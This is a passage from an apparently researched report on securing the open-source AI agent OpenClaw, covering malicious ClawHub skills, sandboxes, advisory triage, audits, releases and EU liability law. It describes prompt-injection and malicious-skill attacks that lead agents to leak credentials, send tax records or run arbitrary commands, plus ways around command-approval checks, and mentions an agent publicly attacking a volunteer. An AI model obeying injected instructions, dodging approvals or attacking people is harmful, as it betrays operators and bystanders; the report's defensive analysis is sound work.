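Banning publishers has worked better than one might expect from the scanners' record. When Zhao and colleagues checked the registry again on 15 July, they found only 23 of the 627 malicious skills they had identified, all with warning labels. Everything from the two largest accounts was gone. The bans worked because a few accounts had published so many of the skills, but a banned attacker could open a new account and wait a week.

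Limiting how many skills a new account can publish would make mass uploads harder. With a limit of five in an account's first months, the attacker who published 677 skills from one account would have needed 136 accounts. Few honest beginners would notice the limit. Requiring proof of identity would deter more attackers, but some legitimate programmers prefer to stay anonymous, and a verified publisher's account can still be stolen. O'Reilly described such a theft to 404 Media as "hijacking trust they've already placed in someone else".

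The registry could also have people review the most popular skills. Xiong and Zhang found that the most-downloaded 1% of listings, about 650 skills, accounted for 21% of all downloads. Reviewing a skill would take much longer than reviewing a typical appeal, but 650 is a manageable number. An attacker who inflated his skill's download count would move it up the review queue. Someone would also have to review each new version, or an author could add something harmful after the skill passed.

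### Limiting what a skill can do

Phone apps usually have to ask for access to the camera or contacts, but an agent following a skill's instructions can use whatever access it already has. Xiong and Zhang searched skills for signs of twelve kinds of powerful access, such as running commands or reading passwords, and found at least one in 85% of those they could read. Only 450 of the nearly 154,000 matches came from a formal declaration by the skill's author, and the rest came from the skill's wording. OpenClaw could enforce separate permissions for each skill only if skill authors started declaring what access their skills need. It would also have to work out which skill had prompted an action, which may be difficult when the model has read several.

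Approval prompts are simpler, but people tire of them. "By the tenth prompt, you're not reading anymore," O'Reilly told The Stack. The agent may also repeat a malicious skill's explanation of why a command is necessary, so the operator hears the attacker's argument from an assistant she trusts.

A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention. OpenClaw's own sandbox is off by default, but operators can also use products such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, which Cisco (2026) describes as blocking network access unless a rule allows it. The controls run outside the agent, so a malicious skill can't get the agent to switch them off. The network block would probably have stopped the weather tool from sending credentials to an unknown address.

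A sandbox would not have stopped the Mac version of ClawHavoc if the operator had pasted the command into her own terminal, outside the sandbox. It would also do little about biased financial advice, which reaches her as an ordinary answer. But a sandbox makes cleaning up easier. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that, after one use, made every later session of the agent download and run the attacker's code, even if the operator never used the skill again. An operator can delete a sandbox and start again, whereas on her own computer she would have to find everything the skill had changed.

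Researchers could also run each new skill in a sandbox and watch what it does before anyone installs it. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate test, but expensive to run on a whole registry. It could still miss a skill that behaves well at first and downloads new instructions later.

### Who invited the trust?

OpenClaw's maintainers treat installed plugins as trusted local code, so Steinberger lists "plugins execute code" among "wonderfully dumb" false reports. He has a point, since no patch could let a plugin run code and also guarantee that the code is safe. Skills are easier to restrict than plugins, but on an ordinary installation they can do about as much harm.

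O'Reilly argued that before people install a skill, they assume it is safe because an official registry lists it and thousands of others seem to have downloaded it. He complained that the site encouraged them to sort by popularity. He argued this as an outsider in January, and within weeks the project had appointed him its lead security adviser.

The project's own statements support both sides. In February OpenClaw told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe" and advised them to start with publishers they trusted. In June it wrote that, to get the most from the software, users "need to trust" that skills and plugins "have been thoroughly vetted". It also conceded that skills deserved their reputation for being insecure.

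The critics have the better argument about ClawHub, because the registry's owner decides who may publish, which skills appear first, what a "pass" requires and how quickly to remove a reported skill. In mid-May the page for the skill with 22 megabytes of padding still showed an overall pass. An operator who checked that page before installing the skill was trusting ClawHub's judgement much more than the skill author's. The maintainers can't be responsible for everything strangers write, though, and an operator who installs a skill from an unknown website is mostly to blame herself.

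## Can a small project handle the reports, audits and releases that mass use demands?

In January 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers had little time to review skills, sort reports, write fixes and publish releases. Steinberger made every release himself, and most of the people who helped him had other jobs. It is unfair to blame a hobby project for not doing work its members had no time to do, but this defence gets weaker as a project gains staff and sponsors.

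### Twelve reports a day

Between 10 January and 30 April, people filed 1,309 security advisories with OpenClaw, according to the project's account of its security work. That is an average of about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, so 28 were presumably still open. Steinberger recalled that he used to stop everything else for an advisory, and wrote that "fifteen times a day breaks the process".

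If each report took an hour to read, test and answer, the work would have taken about 80 hours a week, or two full-time jobs, not counting the time to write fixes. The hour is a guess, since a nonsensical report may take minutes to reject and a real flaw can take days.

Other projects had the same trouble. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, stopped paying for vulnerability reports because too many sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could exploit. OpenClaw could not use this remedy because it did not pay for reports. The people who flooded it with them probably wanted recognition, or publicity for a security product.

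Some of the automated reports were good, though. In mid-February, Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that his company's AI analyser had found 15 of the first 73 published flaws. The worst, in an extension for phone calls, let an anonymous caller get past the list of permitted numbers and reach the agent. AISLE sells this kind of analysis and the article is partly an advertisement, but the maintainers had accepted all 15 findings.

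Proposed code changes, which GitHub calls pull requests, arrived in similar quantities. Fort counted 3,400 open in February. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainer Josh Lehman described contributors who ran "automated software factories" and had opened several hundred each. Others copied people's pull requests to build a record of accepted work, which the maintainers had been using to decide whom to trust.

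By 26 August the repository had more than 80,000 commits (saved changes), or about 290 a day since November. That is more code than a few people can review carefully, and the maintainers increasingly use AI tools to help.

### What a rejection means

The maintainers published 14 of the 109 reports marked "critical" and closed the other 95, or 87%. Steinberger concluded from this that the closer a report was to critical, the more likely it was to be nonsense. The figures fit that pattern, since the maintainers closed only 54% of the remaining 1,200 reports. But the 87% may be too high if they lowered the severity of some reports before publishing them. Those reports would no longer be counted as critical, while rejected ones would keep the label their authors had given them.

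A bigger difficulty is that the maintainers judged all these reports by their own trust model. A report could fail because its author had imagined a flaw or because it described a real risk the maintainers had declared out of scope. OpenClaw's security policy also allows them to close a report that may describe a real flaw if someone else reported the flaw first or if the report lacks a working demonstration on a current version. The maintainers may even fix a problem they don't count as a vulnerability.

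The 746 closed reports therefore include an unknown mixture of false alarms, duplicates and accepted risks. Outsiders can't separate them, because closed reports are not public. A report of an email that got an unsandboxed agent to send out tax records would be counted together with the complaint, which Steinberger mocks, that someone who already has the token can misuse it.

The trust model can also make a report more serious. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a flaw in the check that stops the AI model from changing saved settings. The maintainers rated its severity high because their policy tells them not to trust the model. They might otherwise have dismissed the report, since only the owner could reach the faulty feature and the same policy treats the operator as trusted.

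On 8 February, OpenClaw's policy file was 2.3 kilobytes long, and the project asked reporters for little more than the steps to reproduce a problem and a description of its impact. A later version of the file is about six times as long. For the fastest handling, the project asks reporters to identify the exact lines of code, demonstrate the problem on a current version and explain why it is in scope.

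This moves much of the work from the maintainers to the reporters, which is reasonable when a machine can write a report in seconds, but it suits professionals better than ordinary users. If the mother in the earlier example noticed that her agent had sent a strange email, she could supply none of the required information. Her best option would be to post a complaint on a forum and hope a programmer took an interest.

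### Where the accepted flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University analysed 470 advisories dated between 31 January and 15 April. These probably all come from the accepted group, since outsiders can't read the others. They arrived in three waves: 73 by 16 February, 150 in the last twelve days of February, and 247 from March to mid-April. During the second wave, about 12 arrived each day while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first.

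The rate then fell to about five a day, which supports Steinberger's statement that reports declined as the software improved. Researchers may also have lost interest once the easiest flaws were gone, or the stricter policy may have discouraged them.

Suwansathit and colleagues call the first wave a coordinated audit, but Fort lists many separate people credited for the same 73 advisories. One of them, Vincent Koc, reported nine of the advisories. He told GitHub that he took up security to get Steinberger's attention after Steinberger ignored him. Koc is now chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation.

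The Texas team sorted the advisories by the part of the system they affected, and compared them with an earlier sample of 190.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories by 15 April | Share | Share in February sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | 21.1% |
| Channels | 119 | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% | 24.2% |
| Passing the model's requests to tools | 69 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
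| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% | 0% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 high. But the table partly reflects which reports the maintainers accept. They treat prompt injection on its own as out of scope, so a small number of advisories about the text the model reads does not mean that such text is safe.

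The 39 sandbox flaws affected people who had followed the maintainers' advice and turned the sandbox on. OpenClaw used to pass its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, so anyone who could influence those settings could give sandboxed code access to the rest of the computer. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues infer that the isolation had depended on Docker's defaults, not on anything OpenClaw enforced.

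### Why repairs to one layer left other routes open

Their main finding is that each part of OpenClaw ran its own trust check before accepting a request, and no single check covered the whole path from an incoming message to a command on the computer. Fort had similarly noticed in February that most of AISLE's findings involved the same question, whether a caller had permission, which OpenClaw's developers had answered separately in each place.

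Three flaws in OpenClaw show how such gaps combine. First, its code for outgoing messages would connect to any gateway address it received. Second, the model could supply that address in a tool call, and OpenClaw would send its login token there, so an attacker who had manipulated the model could collect the token. Third, anyone with the token could rewrite the list of commands that ran without approval. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the flaws as moderate or high in severity, but together they let such an attacker run any command.

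The maintainers fixed all three, and that attack no longer works. But suppose an attack needs three steps, and any of four different flaws is enough for each step. There are then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Fixing one flaw leaves 48, and fixing one at every step still leaves 27. To stop every combination by patching, the maintainers would have to find and fix every flaw at one of the steps. A single sound check at that step, applied to every request, would also stop attacks that used flaws nobody had found yet.

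OpenClaw's rules on commands show how hard patching can be. The software checked a command's text to decide whether it was on the approved list. In late February the maintainers fixed three ways to get around this check: splitting a command across lines, running it through another program, and abbreviating a forbidden option. In August, the notes for version 2.0 listed more fixes for the same three problems.

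The August version also moved towards the broader check that Suwansathit and colleagues recommend, though these changes do little for operators who leave approvals off. When approvals are on and OpenClaw can't tell what a command would launch, it may ask the operator again. An approval now applies only to the exact request, session and person, and OpenClaw checks that a script hasn't changed since the operator approved it.

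In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much extra controls help. In their experiments, attacks succeeded with a probability of 0.24 against a single agent and 0.86 against seven agents, any one of which could trigger an action. Most of the increase comes from the number of agents, since seven independent chances of 0.24 give 1 − 0.76⁷, or about 0.85. Filters on the agents' actions and commands reduced the probability of compromise by only 0.10. Few people at home run seven agents like this, but the result is a reason not to rely on one more filter when attackers have many ways in.

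### From one person to a release process

The maintainers had a sensible release plan before the rush. OpenClaw's *Development Channels* (2026), last updated on 21 January, describes sending each build to beta testers before promoting it to everyone else. But Steinberger carried out the plan alone, and nobody else had to approve a release, even if he had missed something. A thief with his publishing account might have been able to send a malicious version to every user. This danger was realistic, since bots had taken his old GitHub username within minutes in January.

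By the spring, a second person, employed by the foundation, shared the work, and each release went through scripted checks and a sign-off. OpenClaw's *Release Branches* says the main package is published from GitHub's servers through *trusted publishing*, in which the package registry accepts uploads from an approved automated process, so the maintainers don't need to keep a permanent publishing password that somebody could steal.

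OpenClaw's release procedure now has many steps. Tests cover fresh installations, upgrades and messages on several systems. A known vulnerability in a dependency (other people's code that the program relies on) blocks the release. The maintainers also rehearse going back to an earlier version in case they publish a bad one. But the release script automatically approves any checkpoint that its permissions allow, so a second person may not look at every step.

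With a new version about every two days, cautious operators also had to choose between constant changes and falling behind on security fixes. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* (long-term support) introduced a slower "extended-stable" version for them. The first, 2026.6.33, combined version 2026.6.11 with security and reliability fixes from later versions.

The maintainers start a new extended-stable line each month and promise to support it for at least one month, whereas business software often gets years of support. They describe the line only as a step towards long-term support (LTS). It does not include the Mac and Windows apps or the Docker images, and at first the maintainers named only Slack, Discord and OpenAI's Codex as supported plugins for it. Someone who uses WhatsApp is therefore probably better off with the ordinary stable version, which the maintainers recommend to most people.

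### Who supplied the extra hands

The project could not have done much of this without outside help. NVIDIA contributed engineers early on, and Tencent later added full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub. Blacksmith provides the computing power for tests.

GitHub runs a fund that pays projects to improve their security, and its *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes OpenClaw's part in it. Each project gets $10,000 over a year and three weeks of training. OpenClaw's maintainers came away with a plan for responding to incidents, and they checked the automated processes that build and test the software. In *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub also promised each project $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service.

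Some of these companies have a direct interest in the result. Tencent distributes QClaw and Microsoft built Scout, so a flaw fixed in OpenClaw may be one fewer to fix in their own products. It is therefore fair to ask distributors to pay for some of the work. But Steinberger told GitHub that companies more often keep their own copy of a project and contribute nothing back.

Donated help has drawbacks. A company can withdraw its engineers when its plans change, and Tencent's direct line for sharing vulnerabilities may let it patch sooner than smaller distributors, some of which were already late with fixes. But the help also means users can reasonably expect more from the project. In January it would have been unfair to demand a full security team from one programmer and some volunteers. By August, when version 2.0 came out, the project had a foundation with employees, full-time engineers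 from Tencent and support from several of the world's largest technology companies.

### The audit by Trail of Bits

In June OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started a programme to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 pull requests and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. The firm recognised that AI models were also overwhelming maintainers with plausible false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers therefore review each finding before the maintainers see it, then help write patches and tests.

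OpenClaw was one of the projects. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own report, reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which none was critical, 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The maintainers fixed everything that needed action in version 2026.8.1 and in July's extended-stable version.

The 24 flaws came from 27 private advisories. If the other three were mistakes or duplicates, nearly nine in ten of the auditors' reports were useful. By comparison, the maintainers had published only 41% of all the reports they received up to April. Human review before submission seems to save maintainers a lot of time.

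The auditors reported no critical findings, which is encouraging after the maintainers had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April. But the auditors were one team with limited time, while hundreds of people had taken part in the earlier search, so the results aren't directly comparable. An audit also goes out of date quickly when OpenClaw's developers make 290 commits a day, or about 2,000 a week.

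The flaws had familiar causes. Permissions got lost when one agent request led to another, the program sometimes checked one thing and then acted on something else, and it used several internal names for the same person or object. Suwansathit and colleagues had described much the same weakness in April, so the problem of piecemeal checks had persisted through hundreds of individual fixes. The auditors also found that a long-running agent could keep access after its operator had withdrawn it.

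OpenAI set up the programme, employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw, though the auditors came from another firm. A code audit also can't settle arguments about the defaults, such as whether the sandbox should be on.

### A fix does nothing until someone installs it

Very little public data shows how quickly OpenClaw's users install fixes. The best clue is the early February scan in which 78% of exposed control panels still carried one of the project's old names, about ten days after the final renaming. The scan covered only exposed installations, some of which may have been abandoned, but it suggests that many people were slow to update.

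If the maintainers take one day to write a fix and a user takes 30 days to install it, the user is exposed for 31 days after the report. Halving the maintainers' time would shorten the exposure by half a day, while an automatic update could shorten it by most of a month. According to OpenClaw's *Release channels*, the extended-stable version can notify operators of an update but never installs it automatically. That suits a company that tests updates first, but a household may ignore the notice.

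Open development can reveal a flaw before users can install the fix. OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* describes a flaw that let a command run with settings the operator had not seen when she approved it. The maintainers had already put the fix in the public code, and left a note to publish the advisory only once users could install version 2026.4.2. Waiting was sensible, but an attacker reading the code changes could have worked out the flaw before that version existed. GitHub lets maintainers prepare a fix in private, which shortens the time between the fix becoming public and its release.

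### How an AI company releases an agent in stages

An AI company that runs its own service has other ways to keep a new agent from spreading too fast. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude for Chrome, an agent that controls a web browser, to 1,000 subscribers and put everyone else on a waiting list. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reported that across 123 test cases, prompt injection attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safety measures and 11.2% with them. Anthropic also blocked the agent from some types of site, such as financial services, and then gradually let in more subscribers.

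A success rate of 11.2% is still high for an agent that can act in somebody's accounts, and Anthropic's tests don't show how many real attacks the pilot prevented. But the pilot's limit of 1,000 users, which Steinberger had no way to impose on his own users, makes an attack less attractive. The hypothetical attack described earlier cost $5,000 to build and earned $20 per victim. If it worked on 11.2% of 1,000 users, it would bring in $2,240, so the attacker would lose money.

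Once code is public under an open licence, its author can't limit the number of users, take the program back or force old copies to update. The author also can't block a dangerous website for everyone, because there is no central service that all the agents have to use. Shadow's warning that the public should stay away was the closest OpenClaw came to a waiting list, and people could ignore it.

A developer can still test with a small group before publishing the code, send releases to beta testers first, or leave out a risky feature until it is ready. The maintainers can also limit what they host themselves, for example by capping the number of skills a new ClawHub account may publish. A distributor that hosts OpenClaw could admit customers gradually, much as Anthropic did.

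### What a small project can afford

Writing down the threat model is the easiest useful step and might take an afternoon. OpenClaw's experience is good evidence that this helps with sorting reports, because the maintainers could point to a written rule when they closed one. The evidence that it reduces attacks is much weaker, but an author who has written down that the network must be private may at least notice when people begin to install the program on rented servers.

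Automated scanning costs little, but someone has to spend time reading the reports. AISLE's 15 accepted findings show that an AI tool can find serious flaws in this sort of code. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, describes a free service that has sent maintainers reports with proposed fixes since October. A proposed fix saves work only if it is correct, so somebody still has to understand and test it.

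A project that requires a second person to approve releases needs someone trustworthy who is available when an urgent fix is ready. The case for requiring a second approver rests mostly on attacks elsewhere, such as the tampered release of the coding assistant Cline. There is no public example of the second approver stopping a bad OpenClaw release. Still, a few hours' delay is worth accepting when someone with a stolen account could send a malicious release to every user.

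Removing code takes more work and may annoy people who used the missing feature. OpenClaw's maintainers moved functions out of the core program into plugins and reduced its dependencies, so operators no longer have to run code for functions they don't need. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, October 2026) quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who called this kind of reduction "the one thing that reliably works". Anthropic had used Claude to look for such improvements in 25 open-source projects. The 493 issues show that there is plenty of code to remove, but they don't show how many attacks removing it would prevent.

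A shared routine for checking identity also takes work up front, but Suwansathit and colleagues argue that it would have prevented all 13 name-matching flaws. It would have been easiest to write before developers had built each messaging connection separately.

Training takes maintainers weeks, though a grant can pay for some of that time. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports security improvements at 67 projects in an earlier round of its fund. However, GitHub chose the projects and was describing its own programme, and completed improvements don't show that break-ins fell.

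A professional audit is usually too expensive for a hobby project unless a sponsor pays. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said the programme had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the project had been audited the year before. The firm chose a favourable quotation, but OpenClaw's 24 confirmed flaws are further evidence that expert review is useful. Sponsors are likely to choose famous projects, so a tool may get its audit only after the rush of users has begun.

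Supporting an old version is probably the commitment that takes the most work, because the maintainers have to adapt each important fix to it and test the fix again until support ends. Larger projects also limit such support. LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to many companies' models, restricted active support to its four most recent stable lines in June. LiteLLM's *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026) then announced a one-month trial of a long-term support version for November. For most small projects, a reliable automatic update would be a better use of the time.

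## What does the law require of a hobby project?

The European Union's software rules depend mainly on who supplies a program and whether they make money from it, so the same code can bring almost no legal duties for one person and many for another. A company that sells software similar to a hobby project in the EU will soon have to deal with its vulnerabilities for five years in most cases, while supporting an old version for even a month is a lot of work for volunteers.

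The two most important laws are new. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began in September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027. The Product Liability Directive sets out who must pay when a defective product causes harm, and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

### What the licence excludes

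OpenClaw comes with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code, as long as they keep the copyright notice when they pass it on. The licence provides the software "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and states that the authors and copyright holders are not liable for any claim or damages arising from the software.

This is a fair bargain between Steinberger and a programmer who downloads his work for free. If a bug deletes her files, the licence gives him a strong defence. But a licence generally binds only people who accept it. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had never installed OpenClaw, so its disclaimer would not defeat a claim by him. He would still have to show that Steinberger had breached a duty to him, which would be difficult because somebody else was running the agent.

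National law can also override a disclaimer. In Germany, for example, nobody can exclude liability in advance for deliberate harm, and standard terms can't exclude it for gross negligence. But German lawyers often treat free software as a gift, and a giver is generally liable only in those two cases. A developer there whose disclaimer is partly invalid may therefore still be protected from liability for ordinary negligence.

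The disclaimer covers only "authors or copyright holders". A company that rents out OpenClaw without having written any of it can't safely rely on those words. It needs its own terms, and consumer law may limit what liability those terms can exclude.

### Why popularity is not enough

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to software that somebody supplies on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". A free download can still be commercial, since companies often give away one product to sell another. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list several signs of commercial activity:

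- charging for the software
- charging more for technical support than it costs to provide
- using the software as a platform for selling other services
- making people accept the processing of their personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability
- accepting donations that exceed the project's costs

The list does not include fame, and the regulation has no threshold for the number of users. Supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the developer doesn't monetise it, however they financed the work. Regular releases, even as frequent as OpenClaw's, don't make it commercial either.

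A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) repeated older EU advice to judge each case by factors such as how regularly the supplier provides the product and what the supplier intends. If the developer earns nothing from a program, the argument that it looks more like a business with a million users than with ten seems weak.

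The sign about personal data could cause more trouble for an AI assistant, because an agent that answers email has to process personal data for reasons other than security. Read literally, the recital might cover almost any email program. But the Commission's example is a fitness app that makes its users accept targeted advertising or unrelated analytics. A developer who never receives the operator's messages is in a very different position from that app's maker.

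Popularity matters once somebody is a manufacturer. A manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes likely uses the manufacturer never intended. Shadow's warning that the public should not use OpenClaw would therefore be a poor defence for a company that knew the public was using it. The manufacturer also has to update the assessment as appropriate while it supports the product. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing threat model drift, and it doesn't apply to a hobbyist.

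### Contributors, stewards and manufacturers

Many people may write an open-source program, but under the Act, the responsible party is whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases. According to the Commission's draft, permission to change the code does not by itself make someone responsible.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Someone who supplies code but doesn't control the project | None |
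| Individual maintainer | A person who controls the project but doesn't supply it commercially | None |
| Open-source steward | An organisation that supports the project over time and keeps it viable | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting |
| Manufacturer | A person or company that supplies the software commercially under its own name | Secure design, risk assessment, updates, documentation and reporting |

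An *open-source steward* has to be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, so an individual can't become one however much work they do. Under the regulation, the software has to be intended for commercial activities, but the steward itself may be a not-for-profit body. The law firm BCLP describes stewards as supporting open-source software for commercial purposes, which could mislead a charity into thinking it was exempt.

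The European Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines under the Act. Manufacturers can face fines of up to €15 million, or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover for a company, according to BCLP.

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer will have to supply its product with a secure default configuration. The argument about OpenClaw's sandbox would then become a legal question for a company that sells a version of the agent. If the company left the sandbox off by default, it would probably have to explain in its risk assessment why its customers were safe enough without it.

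The manufacturer will also have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. At its pace of one release every two days, OpenClaw would produce about 900 versions in five years. The duty is much more realistic for a product that changes so quickly because the European Union allows a manufacturer to fix only the latest substantially changed version, as long as users of older versions can move to it without paying for the software or for changes to their own systems.

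Calling the product a beta would not avoid these duties for long. A manufacturer can release unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for a limited testing period and with a visible notice.

Companies that build open-source code into their products will have to check it with due care, but they won't become responsible for the code's own compliance with the Act. If they find a vulnerability in the code, they will have to tell its maintainers and share any fix they have written. This should partly address Steinberger's complaint about companies that contribute nothing back.

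The Act may do less about harmful skills. It defines software as computer code, which the Commission's draft divides into machine code and source code written in a programming language. Most skills on ClawHub contain only ordinary English, so they may not count as software, even though an agent will carry out their instructions. Hosting software in an open repository also doesn't by itself make the host a supplier. The foundation can therefore have a strong practical responsibility for ClawHub without a manufacturer's legal duties for everything on it.

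### Reporting an attack within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
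| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer also has to inform affected users. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, points out that the duty covers products on the market before December 2027. A company that began selling an OpenClaw-based program last spring therefore has to comply with it before the main rules start.

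A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Oasis Security's demonstration that a website could guess a gateway's password would not be enough. Manufacturers therefore don't have to tell regulators about every one of the hundreds of flaws researchers have found.

But the legal definition of a vulnerability is broader than OpenClaw's. It includes any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers usually reject reports that show only prompt injection. If criminals used emails to make a distributor's agents send out tax records, OpenClaw's policy alone would not release the distributor from its legal duty. The distributor might argue that the weakness was in the model, not its product, but that would be hard to maintain if the product let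 the model send files without asking.

The time limits run from when the manufacturer becomes aware, and that moment is not always clear when a complaint is vague. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. ENISA's reporting platform opened on 11 September without a working field for the time a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so companies need to keep their own records of that time.

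A steward must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It must report severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for development. If somebody stole the foundation's publishing credentials and used them to release malware, that would almost certainly qualify, but a break-in on one operator's laptop would not.

The Act is arguably unclear about when stewards' reporting duties begin. It brings forward Article 14, which contains manufacturers' reporting duties, but not Article 24, which extends those duties to stewards. Read literally, this could give stewards until December 2027. However, the recitals give September 2026 as the date for reporting in general, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, uses that date for stewards. A foundation would be wise to do the same, since the extra work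 is small compared with a dispute about the date.

### When a defective agent causes harm

The Cyber Resilience Act sets rules for how manufacturers make and maintain products. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

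Proving a defect, or that it caused the damage, could still be difficult with an AI agent, since even its developers may not know why the model made a certain choice. The directive therefore lets a court presume either one if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her account is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a claimant win compensation.

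Under the directive's recitals, software is a product whether people install it or use it as an online service. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. But the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the original author, is liable for the software's defects.

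The company can't escape this liability through its contract with the customer. It remains liable even if an attacker contributed to the damage, which matters for a program that strangers may try to manipulate. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Someone who deliberately switched on one of OpenClaw's "dangerously" settings would probably have a weaker case than someone who kept the defaults.

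A missing security update can also count as a defect if the manufacturer was able to supply it. For example, one business product in 360's survey still contained a login flaw after OpenClaw had fixed it. Its distributor had received the original code for free, but under the new rules it could have to pay for harm caused by its delay.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. An agent that wiped a family's photographs could lead to a claim. But if the mother's agent forwarded fifty private messages to a stranger, the originals would still be intact in her mailbox, so she would probably get nothing under the directive unless the leak caused a medically recognised psychological injury or other covered damage. The same would apply to the insult to Shambaugh and the gym customer's lost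 place.

Under a correction published in May 2026, the new directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The old directive, from 1985, continues to apply to earlier products. It is harder to tell when a download reaches the market than when a kettle does. Under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, every copy of an unchanged version reaches the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. But that guidance doesn't apply to other EU laws, so courts may have to decide which directive protects someone who downloads a November 2026 version in January 2027.

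### One project at four stages

Suppose Eva, a programmer in Graz, publishes a free assistant like OpenClaw under the MIT licence. The project attracts sponsors and later moves to a foundation, and then a separate company starts selling a hosted version.

| Stage | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Eva publishes alone | No duties | Excluded |
| Companies sponsor her | No duties, unless they are really paying for the software | Probably excluded on the same condition |
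| A foundation runs the project | Steward | Probably excluded while it supplies the software non-commercially |
| A company sells a hosted version | Often outside the Act, unless customers install something | Manufacturer |

While Eva works alone and earns nothing, her legal position is the same whether she has a thousand users or a million. She could offer optional training without bringing the free program under the Act. If she sold a version with extra features, she would become the manufacturer of that version, but the free one would stay outside the Act. Ordinary national negligence rules could still apply to her.

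In the second stage, 20 companies each give her €500 a month, or €120,000 a year. Her costs, including a reasonable living, are €70,000. The recitals list donations above costs as a sign of commercial activity, but also exempt donations accepted without an intention to make a profit. Under the Commission's final guidance, published in July, a donation link doesn't show an intention to make a profit even if the donations exceed the costs, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

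Eva's €50,000 surplus therefore probably doesn't change her category. It would be different if only sponsors could use certain features, because their donations would then be payments for those features. Giving sponsors early access to security fixes would be a harder case, because Eva could call it a thank-you but a regulator might see it as a paid version of the product.

Eva can't treat the guidance as a guarantee, because it isn't binding, whether or not it has been formally adopted. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Orrick describes the guidance as adopted, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* says the Commission has approved the text and will formally adopt it only when all the language versions are ready.

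In the third stage, Eva gives the project to a foundation with five employees. The foundation becomes a steward, with or without employees, because it is a legal person that provides lasting support for software intended for commercial use. One sign of such use is that manufacturers who build the software into their own products regularly contribute code or money. Eva's contributors still have no duties under the Act.

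The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit this description well. Tencent distributes QClaw and also pays full-time maintainers to work on OpenClaw. The main uncertainty is when the foundation took on the role. Writing about OpenClaw's security work after April, Steinberger referred to OpenAI's commitments "as the Foundation comes together". In the same post, he also described sharing releases with "another OpenClaw Foundation employee", so the foundation apparently had employees before it was fully formed.

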